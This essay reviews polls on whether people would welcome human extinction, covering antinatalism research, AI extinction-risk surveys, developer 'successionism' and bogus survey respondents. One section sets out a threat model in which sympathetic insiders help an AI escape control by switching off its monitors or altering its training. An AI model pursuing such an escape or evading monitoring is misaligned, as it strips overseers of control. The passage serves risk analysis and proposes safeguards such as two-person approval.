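People tend to answer the other two questions more charitably. In an older Pew Research Center survey, 45% said that most people can be trusted, but 59% thought most people try to be fair and 57% thought they try to be helpful. So at least 14% thought most people try to be fair but didn't say that most can be trusted. They may have taken the trust question to be about prudence, since someone who thinks nine people in ten are honest can still be careful in case they meet the tenth.

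None of the three questions is about whether people should exist, and many people who distrust others seem to think extinction would be bad. In the American surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 67.2% said that extinction would be bad. If the two sets of respondents were comparable, at least 42% of Americans would think human extinction bad and also decline to say that most people can be trusted. Even if all of the 6.7% who said extinction would be good were distrustful, they would make up only about one in eleven distrustful people.

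The decline in trust is also poor evidence that more people now accept extinction. Hazlitt reports that Americans have liked each other less and less since the 1970s, but the long-running survey question about trust does not measure liking, and no comparable series exists on extinction.

### Polls on a world with fewer people, or none

No sound national poll appears to have asked whether the world would be better off without humans. Coleman and colleagues asked online volunteers a similar question. Torres's survey, run through Daily Nous, includes a statement about a world without humanity, but only philosophy students and professors could take it.

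Polling companies have asked about human extinction without asking whether it would be good or bad. In a YouGov (2022) survey of 1,747 British adults, 9% thought a human extinction event was likely in their lifetime and 79% thought it unlikely. When asked how long humans will take to die out, 3% said less than 100 years, 23% said humans never will, and 27% didn't know.

The British respondents also said whether the government should have contingency plans for various threats. Only 5% opposed a plan for a pandemic and 8% opposed one for nuclear war. These low figures are weak evidence that few respondents would welcome extinction. People who would welcome it might be expected to oppose such plans, but they might still want a pandemic plan to protect them from diseases that would leave nearly everyone alive. Some of those who opposed the plans may only have thought they would be useless or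 expensive.

YouGov's *Extinction* (2022) found that 74% of 1,000 US adult citizens supported scientists who try to prevent animal species from going extinct, and 10% said scientists should bring back the Tyrannosaurus rex and release it in its original habitat. The only published question about humans was how long it will take for us to die out. Of the respondents, 7% said less than 100 years, 21% said never and 31% were not sure.

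Other polls concern the number of people or the damage they do. In *Do you think the U.S. would be better off or worse off* (2026), YouGov asked 2,687 American adults to imagine the country with 100 million fewer people, which would still leave well over 200 million. No more than 29% chose any one answer. The question didn't specify how the population would shrink, so some respondents may have thought of lower immigration or deportations, and others of fewer births or less traffic.

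The Center for Biological Diversity's *Survey* (2020) reports that 73% of Americans think the world's population is growing too fast, and that nearly three quarters agree this growth is driving other animals to extinction. The Center is a conservation group that campaigns on the issue, and a neutral pollster might have got lower figures. People who think the population is growing too fast may also only want it to grow more slowly.

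Pollsters have also asked about the harm people do without asking what should be done about it. YouGov asked 23,005 American adults how they thought people had changed the planet (*Thinking about the overall impact of people on the planet*, 2024). The answers alone do not show whether someone who regrets the changes wants cleaner energy, more nature reserves or fewer people, and none of these is a wish for extinction.

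### A "nihilism" about looking after one's family

The most misleading figure in this literature may be the 48% who agreed with a statement of "nihilism". Randle and Eckersley (2015) report it in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*. In early 2013 they surveyed 2,073 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia through an online panel, using quotas to match each sample to its country by age, sex and region.

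Participants rated how likely it was that humans would "be wiped out" within 100 years, and 24% put the chance at 50% or more. The participants then said whether they agreed with six statements about the future, two each expressing nihilism, fundamentalism and activism.

Randle and Eckersley describe nihilism as a loss of belief in a social or moral order. Their "strong" statement of it is that the future of the world looks grim, so "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". Their "weak" statement, which 34% agreed with, is that we should enjoy life now and not worry about what may happen to the world later. Neither statement expresses indifference to human survival, and the strong one expresses concern for the people closest to us, so someone storing food to keep their children alive in a disaster would probably agree with it.

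Many participants who agreed with the strong statement had not given up on the world either. Seventy-eight percent of participants agreed with the strong statement of activism, that we need to transform our worldview and way of life to create a better future, so at least 26% must have agreed with both statements.

The overlap was larger among people who put the chance of extinction at 50% or more. Of these, 60% agreed with the strong statement of nihilism, compared with 44% of the others, and 77% agreed with the strong statement of activism, about the same as the others (78%). At least 37% must therefore have agreed with both. People who thought extinction likely were more inclined to look after their own, but about as likely as the others to want change.

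The two nihilism statements do not seem to measure a single attitude. People who agreed with one statement of fundamentalism tended to agree with the other, and the same was true of activism, but not of nihilism. The researchers suggest that the weak statement captures more than nihilism. The strong one probably does too. The 48% are not comparable to the small High Chaos group, whose members Arceneaux and colleagues also described as nihilists, because the 48% worry about their families, while the High Chaos group say they enjoy disasters.

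### Antinatalism and the end of humanity

Antinatalism is more directly connected to extinction than distrust or pessimism is. If nobody had any more children, the species would end when the last people now alive died, in a little over a century.

*What's up with anti-natalists?* (Schönegger, 2021) summarizes the asymmetry that Benatar's argument for the view starts from. The absence of harm is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of a benefit is bad only if it deprives someone. Suppose a couple decide not to have a child whose life would contain a great deal of happiness and some pain. The pain they prevented counts in favor of their decision, but the lost happiness does not count against it, because the child never existed to miss it. Together with his bleak view of human life, the asymmetry leads Benatar to conclude that having children is always wrong.

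Other antinatalists argue that nobody can consent to being born, or that each additional person harms the environment. Some versions are much narrower and apply, for example, only to parents whose children are likely to be miserable.

Antinatalism would end humanity only if it persuaded nearly everyone to have no children. If a fifth of women had none, the rest could keep the population stable by having about 2.6 each, since 0.8 × 2.6 is roughly 2.1, the average needed in a country with low child mortality. Antinatalists who act on their belief also have no children to pass it on to, which makes it harder to spread.

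An antinatalist can also accept extinction as a consequence of their view without wanting anyone to die sooner, because killing people causes the kind of harm that is bad according to the asymmetry argument. Most people do not regard universal childlessness as a relief, judging by the sterilization version of the 2019 experiments.

### Antinatalist views and dark personality traits

Schönegger tested whether people who agree with antinatalist arguments tend to score higher on the "dark triad" of personality traits. These are Machiavellianism (cynicism about morality and self-advancement to the detriment of others), narcissism (vanity and self-admiration) and psychopathy (low empathy and disregard for ordinary moral rules). He measured them as tendencies in ordinary people, not as clinical diagnoses. Another possibility was that people who agree with the arguments are unusually compassionate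 and cannot bear the thought of future suffering.

In February 2020 he paid 276 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 30 cents each to complete a survey. They rated their agreement with nine statements for each trait, answered 20 questions about symptoms of depression and chose between gambles that revealed how much they disliked risk. They also read four short arguments or statements in favor of antinatalism and rated each from 1 ("disagree") to 5 ("agree"):

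| Version | Idea | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Benatar's asymmetry | 2.52 |
| Simple | A shorter form of the asymmetry | 2.52 |
| Misanthropic | Humans do so much harm that procreation is wrong | 2.93 |
| Local | Parents who expect their children to be miserable should not have them | 3.20 |

Participants also had to summarize one of the arguments in their own words. Schönegger excluded 82 people who could not, which left 194.

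Agreement with antinatalism, summed across the four versions, correlated at 0.62 with psychopathy, 0.54 with depression, 0.49 with Machiavellianism and 0.29 with narcissism. These correlations are large for personality research, and psychopathy alone statistically accounted for 39% of the variation in antinatalist views. Risk aversion was not significantly related to these views.

Psychopathy was more strongly correlated with the simple version and the asymmetry argument (0.59 each) than with the misanthropic version, the statement about the harm humans do (0.49). Agreement with antinatalism also correlated at 0.40 with willingness to sacrifice one person for the greater good in imaginary dilemmas, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley. This doesn't clearly bring antinatalists closer to the pool, because people who would sacrifice one stranger to save several others are trying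 to save lives.

Two months later, Schönegger repeated the survey with 99 of the same participants. He also reported the original correlations with the 82 excluded people put back in. Together, the results follow a revealing pattern:

| Trait | Everyone in the first survey | After exclusions | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
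| Narcissism | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

All three correlations shrank as the sample included fewer people who had failed the comprehension test or did not come back. We would expect this if some participants tended to agree with everything, as some may have done on the Need for Chaos scale, because agreeing raises the antinatalism score and most of the personality scores. The three traits also correlated more strongly with one another in this sample than in a large review of earlier studies. Machiavellianism and narcissism, for instance, correlated at 0.55, compared with 0.34 in the review.

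A habit of agreeing probably can't explain the whole link, because psychopathy and Machiavellianism still correlated at about 0.5 with antinatalist views in the follow-up. Schönegger considers their role robust but says the antinatalism and personality questions may both measure a more general negative attitude toward life. He also expected that the pandemic, which began between the two surveys, might make people more antinatalist, but agreement with the misanthropic version fell from 2.93 to 2.44. The survey did not record who gave which answers, so we can't tell whether people changed their minds or the keener antinatalists dropped out.

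The role of depression can also be interpreted in two ways. Depressed people may undervalue life because of their mood, or they may see its drawbacks more clearly than others do. Schönegger leans toward the first explanation, but his data are consistent with both.

Meehan, Zeigler-Hill and Shackelford (2024), in *Dark personality traits and anti-natalist beliefs*, tried to replicate and extend this finding with more detailed measures of each trait. They also examined whether "primal world beliefs", a person's most general beliefs about what kind of place the world is, might link dark traits to antinatalism. Someone who sees the world as dangerous and joyless has a reason not to bring a child into it, whatever their character.

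In PsyPost's *Dark triad personality traits are more common among those who believe procreation*, Schönegger criticized his first study for covering only laypeople and not using a validated scale. He then developed one with Maier and Bastos. In *Introduction and validation of the Short Antinatalism Scale (S-ANS)*, they reduced 22 statements from the philosophical literature to 12, in four studies with 1,088 participants. They point out that earlier studies all used improvised measures, which makes the results hard to compare.

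### How common is antinatalism?

None of these studies provides a reliable estimate of how many people think procreation is wrong. Schönegger's averages are compatible with very different numbers of antinatalists, even though three of the four are below the midpoint of 3.

Answers to the misanthropic version had an average of 2.93 and a standard deviation of 1.44. For an answer *x*, the product (*x* − 1)(*x* − 3) is 8 if *x* is 5, 3 if *x* is 4, and zero or negative for lower answers. Based on the published figures, this product averaged about 1.93, so at least 1.93/8, or 24%, of participants must have chosen 4 or 5. The same figures would also fit a sample in which 64% chose 4 and everyone else chose 1.

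Even the lower limit is more than three times the share of Americans who told Coleman and colleagues that extinction would be good. The samples differ, and participants in Schönegger's study had just read an argument for the view. Some may have agreed that people should stop having children because humans do too much harm, without noticing that the species would end if everyone complied. Others may have accepted that consequence and still thought extinction would be bad.

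The number of people without children does not show how many think having children is wrong, so surveys need to ask directly. People may be childless because they are young, have no partner, cannot conceive, cannot afford a child or prefer a different life. None of these reasons implies that other people's children should not have been born. People can also come to believe in antinatalism after having children.

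Worries about the climate are closer to antinatalism but usually fall short of it. The Federalist's *A happier society would have more children* (2022), an opinion piece, cites a 2020 Morning Consult survey in which one in four adults (presumably those without children) named climate change as a reason to remain childless. It also cites a study in ten countries in which nearly 40% of people aged 16 to 25 said climate change made them hesitant to have children. Such hesitation is about their own plans and could disappear if the outlook improved. The article also quotes a 28-year-old, Isabel, who thinks it "morally wrong to bring a child into the world", which is much closer to the antinatalist view.

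In the 1970s, the General Social Survey asked Americans whether it was "hardly fair to bring a child into the world" given how the future looked. According to *anomia6*, the survey's entry for that question, 544 of 1,504 respondents (36%) agreed in 1973 and 621 of 1,499 (41%) agreed in 1976. These figures are high, but the statement is about the prospects at that time, not about procreation in general. Someone who agreed in 1976 could have been thinking of inflation or nuclear weapons, and could have had children themselves.

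## Polls on AI ending or replacing humanity

Most polls about AI and human extinction ask whether people expect it or fear it, and offer no answer for those who think it would be good. Several such polls came out in the autumn of 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that September, when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely debate the risk of human extinction. Much of the attention went to a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI.

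### How many people expect AI to destroy humanity

On September 13–15, 2026, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Another 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

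In the same poll, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and wanted to pause development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits, and 22% didn't know, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to think destruction almost certain (17% each), but 58% of Harris voters wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters.

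The question about a pause comes a little closer to measuring approval than the question about risk, but it is easy to misread. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk and only 48% chose a pause, at least 15% saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Some of them may have been unsure what to do. Others may have thought the benefits were worth the risk, like a patient who agrees to a dangerous operation but hopes to survive it.

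Support for stopping also depends on the alternatives offered. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave Americans four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it.

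In a newer poll, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 American adults on October 9–13, 2026. They used a panel that Ipsos recruits by random selection, not an opt-in panel, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The table compares this poll with other questions about what people expect.

| Survey | Answer | Share |
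|---|---|---|
| *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, US adults, 2023 | Agree that AI is likely to cause human extinction | 47.9% |
| Politico, US adults, September 2026 | Destruction of humanity "almost certain" or a "significant" risk | 37% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, US adults, October 2026 | "High risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |
| YouGov, several Western countries | AI or robots among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | 9–16% |

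The polls used different questions, so the table does not show that fear of AI has declined, even though the highest figure is the oldest. The 2023 survey used a statement that people could agree with, which tends to produce more "yes" answers than a choice between levels of risk. YouGov's figures are low because people were picking from several causes. Between 53% and 65% of people in each country picked nuclear war, and someone can consider AI a serious risk but put three other dangers ahead of it.

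People who expect AI to destroy humanity can be the keenest to prevent it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

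These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, so their answers are not a reliable guide to public opinion. Still, hardly any of these pessimists seem to have been content with the future they predicted.

### Why "not at all concerned" does not mean approval

Other polls measure how concerned people are. In a March 2026 survey by YouGov, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race, 26% were not very concerned and 19% were not concerned at all. When Quinnipiac asked about future AI systems threatening human survival, 73% were concerned, 14% were "not so concerned" and 11% were "not concerned at all".

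The 19% and the 11% don't show how many people would welcome extinction, because most people who say they are unconcerned may simply think it won't happen. In Politico's poll, 37% did not rate the risk as moderate or higher, while only 25% were unconcerned in Quinnipiac's. If the two samples were comparable, doubt about the danger could account for everyone who was unconcerned. Some of the unconcerned may also expect to die before it could happen, or see no point in worrying about something they can't influence.

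The word "concerned" is ambiguous too. It can mean how worried a person is, which depends on how likely they think extinction is, or how much they would mind if it happened. Someone who thinks human extinction would be the worst thing imaginable, but that no computer could cause it, could sincerely choose either end of the scale.

Quinnipiac's other results suggest that many people who are unconcerned about human survival still want protection from AI. Ninety-one percent of respondents said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems. Since only 9% did not, at least 16% of all respondents must have been both unconcerned and in favor of guardrails, which is nearly two thirds of the unconcerned. They may have been thinking of fraud or lost jobs, so their support for guardrails doesn't prove that they care about human survival, but it doesn't suggest that they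 would side with AI against humanity either.

Changes over time also suggest that a lack of concern about AI ending humanity isn't approval. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals were concerned about this possibility in 2023 and 61% in September 2026. The share of conservatives who were concerned barely changed, from 45% to 44%. If unconcerned people welcomed extinction, these results would mean that almost a fifth of liberals stopped welcoming it within three years, while conservatives' views stayed about the same. It is much more plausible that liberals came to see AI as more dangerous, or that AI became a partisan issue.

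These polls can still give a rough upper limit on the share of Americans who would be pleased to see AI wipe out humanity. Such people would be unlikely to express concern about it, so they probably make up no more than a quarter of Americans, or no more than about 11% if they would all choose the strongest denial of concern. These limits are compatible with the 6.7% who told Coleman and colleagues that extinction would be good, and equally with a share close to zero.

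### No survey asks whether replacement by AI would be good

No published survey appears to have asked the public or AI researchers whether it would be good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because people who would accept the end of humanity on the grounds that machines would carry on are the most likely to sympathize with an AI trying to take over.

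Coleman and colleagues' question can't fill the gap because they did not specify what would exist after humans. Someone who would accept extinction only if a wiser successor took over might well have pictured an empty planet and answered "bad".

Some surveys use wording that sounds close to support for AI replacing humanity. In April 2026, King's College London asked 2,000 people in the UK whether they agreed that "AI is positive for humanity", and 24% did. They were probably thinking of medical research or help with their work rather than of being replaced, since it would be odd to call humanity's disappearance positive for humanity.

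Sympathy for AI is also a poor measure of willingness to let it replace humanity, because people can oppose both mistreating sentient AI and creating it. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* reports a 2023 survey in which 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. In the same survey, 69% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

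*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment above 10%. Kestin and Soares report that the 1,321 researchers who answered one version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the survey for framing its questions around extinction. That dispute is about how likely the researchers really think a catastrophe is, and it doesn't show how many of them would object to one.

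Another question in the survey asked how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans, and gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. A researcher who welcomed extinction therefore had no way to say so. They could have agreed that extinction would be extremely bad "for humans" while believing the universe would be better off with AI in charge.

*AI hopes and fears in numbers*, published by AI Impacts, which ran the survey, warns against inferring attitudes from such forecasts. For example, a researcher who gives a high probability to an extremely bad outcome does not necessarily support research on AI safety. AI Impacts also says that its invitations mentioned progress in the field, not extinction, so researchers with strong views on extinction had no special reason to take part. A survey question about replacement would benefit from the same precaution, because an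 invitation that named the topic might attract mainly strong supporters and opponents.

### Estimates of acceptance among AI developers

Without a survey, the only figures come from personal impressions. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Andrew Critch, who has worked on AI risk since 2012, estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, "feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals". He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

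Critch calls the attitude "successionism", which he defines as foreseeing that AI will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accepting that. In his account, people arrive at it for very different reasons:

- They care more about their own goals, or their group's, than about what happens to humanity.
- They are fixated on something in the short term and ignore what comes afterwards.
- They think humanity is harmful or evil and want to punish it.
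- They would sacrifice humanity for a future of technologically enhanced beings.
- They love an AI and find it romantic to give way to it.
- They see AI systems as humanity's children and think it natural for children to succeed their parents.

Even if Critch's range is right, it includes both people who think extinction would be good and people who would only risk it for something else they want. A developer who cares mainly about getting rich, for example, may have no opinion on whether the world would be better without humans, and might be dismayed to learn that their product was about to kill everyone.

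He also does not say how many people expressed this view or exactly what he asked them. His account could make the view seem more common than it is, because colleagues who know that he works on extinction may be more likely to bring the subject up with him, sometimes to provoke him, and people who calmly say that humanity should die are more memorable than those who don't. But some developers may hide the view because it would shock their colleagues, which would make it seem rarer. There is no way to tell which error is larger.

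Critch's range of 1% to 10% includes the 6.7% of American survey participants who said that extinction would be good, so it gives no reason to think that AI developers are more accepting than the public. In YouGov's March 2026 survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned about technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. But most technology workers are not involved in building advanced AI.

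Journalists have reported similar impressions without figures. In a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, David A. Price described people he called the "cheerful apocalyptics". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* summarizes their philosophy as letting advanced artificial life loose and accepting the result if it surpasses us. Price quotes Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher, who has heard people argue that favoring humans over AI is unjust. According to the extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Lanier thinks that "the number of people who hold that belief is small", but that they occupy "stations of great influence". Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* calls such views "fairly widespread within Silicon Valley". Both descriptions could be true, since a view held by a few hundred people in one region could seem widespread to someone who moves in the same circles.

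Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports from an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Employees of several major AI companies attended, but that doesn't prove they agreed with the idea, since Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, also attended and told the audience that AI should remain a tool. The organizer, Dan Faggella, replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. The reply was partly a joke, but it suggests that Faggella thinks his own view is rare.

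*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that such ideas have gradually gained momentum in recent years. It adds that some advocates, including Faggella, explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying humans but are open to digital species replacing us.

Coxon's resignation post offers a different explanation for why people build something they consider dangerous. TechSpot reports that he believes many at OpenAI have not deeply taken in what is at stake, and that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are locked in a race because they don't trust anyone else to act responsibly. On this account, developers build AI despite the danger and would be horrified by extinction. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* makes a compatible argument that people who work on AI and fear its consequences need some way to live with the conflict. They can tell themselves that the risk is low or that it is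 better for "the good guys" to get there first. Deciding that humanity ought to be replaced would also resolve the conflict, but is less common.

Coxon's view is also an impression, and Coxon had just resigned in protest. But it shows that continuing to work on AI is poor evidence that someone accepts extinction.

### Why a few developers could matter more than many other people

Most people who say that extinction would be good could do little to help a hostile AI, because they can't give it more computing power, change its training or switch off the systems that monitor it. Some AI developers can, so one sympathetic developer might help it more than a million sympathizers elsewhere.

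Suppose that *n* people at a company have enough access to help an AI escape control, and that each independently has a probability *p* of accepting human extinction. The probability that at least one of them accepts it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 100 people, this is about 63% with Critch's lower figure of 1% and more than 99.9% with his upper figure of 10%.

If only one in a hundred of those who accept extinction would also help cause it, the probability that the company employs at least one such person falls to about 1% for the lower figure and 10% for the upper one. The one in a hundred is an illustration, and the probability changes almost in proportion to it. Companies can reduce the danger further by requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. Such a rule would be less effective in teams where several people accept extinction, and these people may be clustered in a few teams because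 colleagues influence one another and choose whom to work with.

Critch is more worried about a slower process in which nobody needs to commit sabotage. He forecasts that 1% to 10% of all humans will tolerate an economy that gradually stops serving people. Industries that build and maintain machines, such as mining and manufacturing, would grow while healthcare, farming and education declined. This could happen even if the AI systems were perfectly obedient, because the people giving them orders would not care whether humanity survived. Better methods for making AI follow instructions would not help in that case.

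One objection is that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. Once they understood what was happening, they could outvote, regulate or dismiss a small minority of developers. This is more reassuring about a decline over decades than about a single act of sabotage, which could be over before anyone else noticed.

Developers who want AI to succeed us may also care which AI does. Those who hope for a worthy successor usually want it to be conscious, or to create more value than humans can. They would also consider it a disaster if an AI killed everyone to pursue a trivial goal, and those most eager for a successor could be among the first to recognize that such an AI wasn't the one they wanted.

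## Polls on political violence and the overcounting of rare attitudes

In the American surveys by Coleman and colleagues, about one in fifteen people said that human extinction would be good. No one has followed up to ask these respondents whether they meant it. Political scientists have done that kind of check on support for political violence, another rare attitude, and found that standard polls had overstated it severalfold.

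### Four experiments on support for violence

In polls published before 2022, estimates of American support for political violence ranged from 8% to 40%. Many of these polls used a question by the political scientists Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, who asked how justified it was for the respondent's own party "to use violence in advancing their political goals these days". There were five possible answers, from "not at all" to "a great deal", and every answer except "not at all" counted as support. Someone who answered at random therefore had an 80% chance of being counted as a supporter.

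In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) suspected that careless answers and the vague word "violence" had inflated these figures. They ran four experiments in 2021 with about 4,900 Democrats and Republicans. In one, which began two days after the attack on the US Capitol, 1,002 people read about a real incident in which a driver hit political opponents or drove through a crowd of them. In another, 1,023 people read an invented story about a murder in Iowa. The researchers then repeated the murder experiment with 1,863 people from YouGov's panel.

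Participants said whether the attacker was justified, whether they supported his actions and whether he should face criminal charges. They also had to name the state where the attack took place, which the story had mentioned up to three times. About 31% got this wrong in the driver experiment and 19% in each of the murder experiments. The table compares the answers of participants who got the state wrong with those of participants who got it right. The "vague question" is a version of Kalmoe and Mason's question with a neutral midpoint.

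| Experiment | Question | Everyone | Named the right state | Named the wrong state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Vague question | 32% | 21% | 55% |
| Driver | Attack justified | 21.1% | 12.1% | 37.9% |
| Murder | Vague question | 29% | 26% | 43% |
| Murder | Attack justified | 10.0% | 4.4% | 33.8% |
| Murder (YouGov) | Vague question | 23% | 19% | 41% |
| Murder (YouGov) | Attack justified | 10.1% | 5.9% | 28.3% |

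Westwood and colleagues report a median of 18.5% for earlier estimates of support for partisan violence and 2.9% for their own. Careless answers explain only part of the difference. In the YouGov experiment, excluding people who named the wrong state lowers support on the vague question from 23% to 19%. Asking about a specific murder lowers it to 5.9%, and asking whether people supported the killer's actions lowers it to 2.9% or less.

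Some of that fall reflects a change in what was asked rather than a correction of errors. A person who approves of throwing stones at a rally but not of murder can truthfully say yes to the vague question and no to the specific one. The question about human extinction is similarly vague because it does not specify how humanity would end.

In the fourth experiment, 1,009 people suggested a sentence for a man convicted of a politically motivated crime, which ranged from protesting without a permit to murder. Nearly half chose community service, the lightest sentence, for the nonviolent crimes, but only 2.6% of attentive participants chose it for murder.

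### Replies from researchers who had found more support

Kalmoe and Mason, in *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence*, replied that their critics had attacked a simplified version of their work. Their book had shown that support depends heavily on the details, with violent answers ranging from 1% to 80% across their questions. The 80% was for approval of the violence of the American Revolution. They also thought the attention test was unfair. It relied on the state, a minor detail in a passage of about 100 words, and the critics had mislabeled some of the states in their own appendix. Aggressive people tend to pay less attention, so excluding everyone who misses the detail would also exclude some people who sincerely approve of violence.

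The published results partly support this objection. Participants clicking at random would choose "justified" about half the time, but only 28.3% of the inattentive YouGov participants chose it. If those who weren't clicking at random had the same views as attentive participants, about half of the inattentive group, or 10% of the whole sample, were clicking at random. The same calculation gives about 12% for the other murder experiment and 21% for the driver experiment. For the simpler question about criminal charges, the figure is only 5% to 9%.

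In *Reply to Kalmoe and Mason*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues pointed out that, besides excluding inattentive participants, they had calculated how much support there could be if those participants' true views were unknown. Among attentive YouGov participants, the 95% interval for support for the murder was 1.8% to 4.2%. If anywhere from none to all of the inattentive participants truly supported it, the interval for all participants would be 0.9% to 25%. If at most a fifth of the inattentive participants did, it would be 0.9% to 6.9%.

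Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, later revised its high estimate of support for political violence. In October 2020 it had found that more than a fifth of Americans would condone violence if the other side won the presidential election. The surveys for its *Tempered expectations and hardened divisions a year into the Biden presidency* used a different attention check, which included the false statement that Barack Obama was the first US president. They also asked half the sample a yes-or-no question before asking how much violence was justified. Among attentive people who received this version with specific definitions or examples, 4% thought violent felonies could be justified, a share equal to about ten million American adults. Two of the group's members are colleagues of Westwood, so this was not a wholly independent test.

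Other researchers continue to report much higher figures. Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Views of democracy and society and support for political violence*, describe a nationally representative survey from 2022, which they have since repeated every year. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* reports that 26.2% of respondents in 2024 thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 17 political aims. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) reports that the share who thought violence justified for at least one aim rose more recently from 32.3% to 35.6%, but that people's own willingness to hurt or kill anyone did not increase overall.

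A person asked 17 questions has 17 chances to be counted as a supporter. If each person had a 2% chance of ticking the wrong answer on each question, and the mistakes were independent, 29% would do so at least once. Real mistakes cluster among careless people, so the effect would be smaller. The 26.2% may also include many people who approved of violence only for an aim such as stopping a massacre, which is very different from wanting to kill political opponents.

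Support is lowest when the question names a serious crime. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* reports that 3% of Americans supported a politically motivated assault and 1.7% a murder. According to Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence. Many more support intimidation* (2025), support for partisan murder was about 3% just before the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and 1% in the weeks after. People who click at random would have no reason to change their answers because of a murder in the news, so most of the original 3% must have understood the question, unless the share of careless respondents happened to fall at the same time. They may still not have meant what they said.

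### People who claim to have visited the Space Station

Some people on opt-in panels don't try to answer truthfully, because they want to finish as many surveys as possible and collect the rewards. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, calls them bogus respondents. In a survey of 11,114 American adults for Pew Research Center in November 2024, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, 8% that they had served on one of the only two Polar-class icebreakers ever built, and 6% that they used a social media platform that does not exist. At least one of four such claims was made by 18% of respondents.

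These claims are especially common among people who say they are young. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes an experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed a license to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true share rounds to zero. Many of these respondents may not be under 30, because bogus respondents sometimes misstate their age to qualify for a survey.

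The effect on a rare opinion can be very large. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a December 2023 poll by The Economist and YouGov in which one in five young Americans seemed to believe that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew asked an identically worded question on a panel that it recruits by random selection from home addresses. In that survey, 3% of people under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group.

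Trap questions about impossible experiences catch many bogus respondents, but not all. In Mercer's survey, 7% of people answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions, and removing everyone who failed a trap question reduced this to 1%. People were also an average of 7 percentage points more likely to choose an answer if it appeared near the top of a list, and the effect was still 3 points after the screening. Common checks, such as excluding people who finish too quickly, miss most bogus respondents.

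Bogus answers can also make two attitudes seem more closely related than they are. If inattentive people overstate both their aggression and their support for violence, the two will be correlated in the survey even if they are unrelated in everyone else. Westwood and colleagues found that the most aggressive people appeared 82 percentage points more supportive of violence than the least aggressive on the vague question. The difference fell to 67 points among attentive people, and to 20 points when the question described a specific crime. The correlations between antinatalism and dark personality traits, or between the Need for Chaos and approval of violence, could be too high for the same reason.

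### Answers written by AI

A more recent worry is that people use AI to answer surveys, and Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling mentions people who do so to fake responses at scale. Meneses's *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making* describes the withdrawal of a well-known 2024 survey that had reported a rise in church attendance in Britain. The case became a warning about AI-assisted fraud and "survey farms", which fill in questionnaires in bulk.

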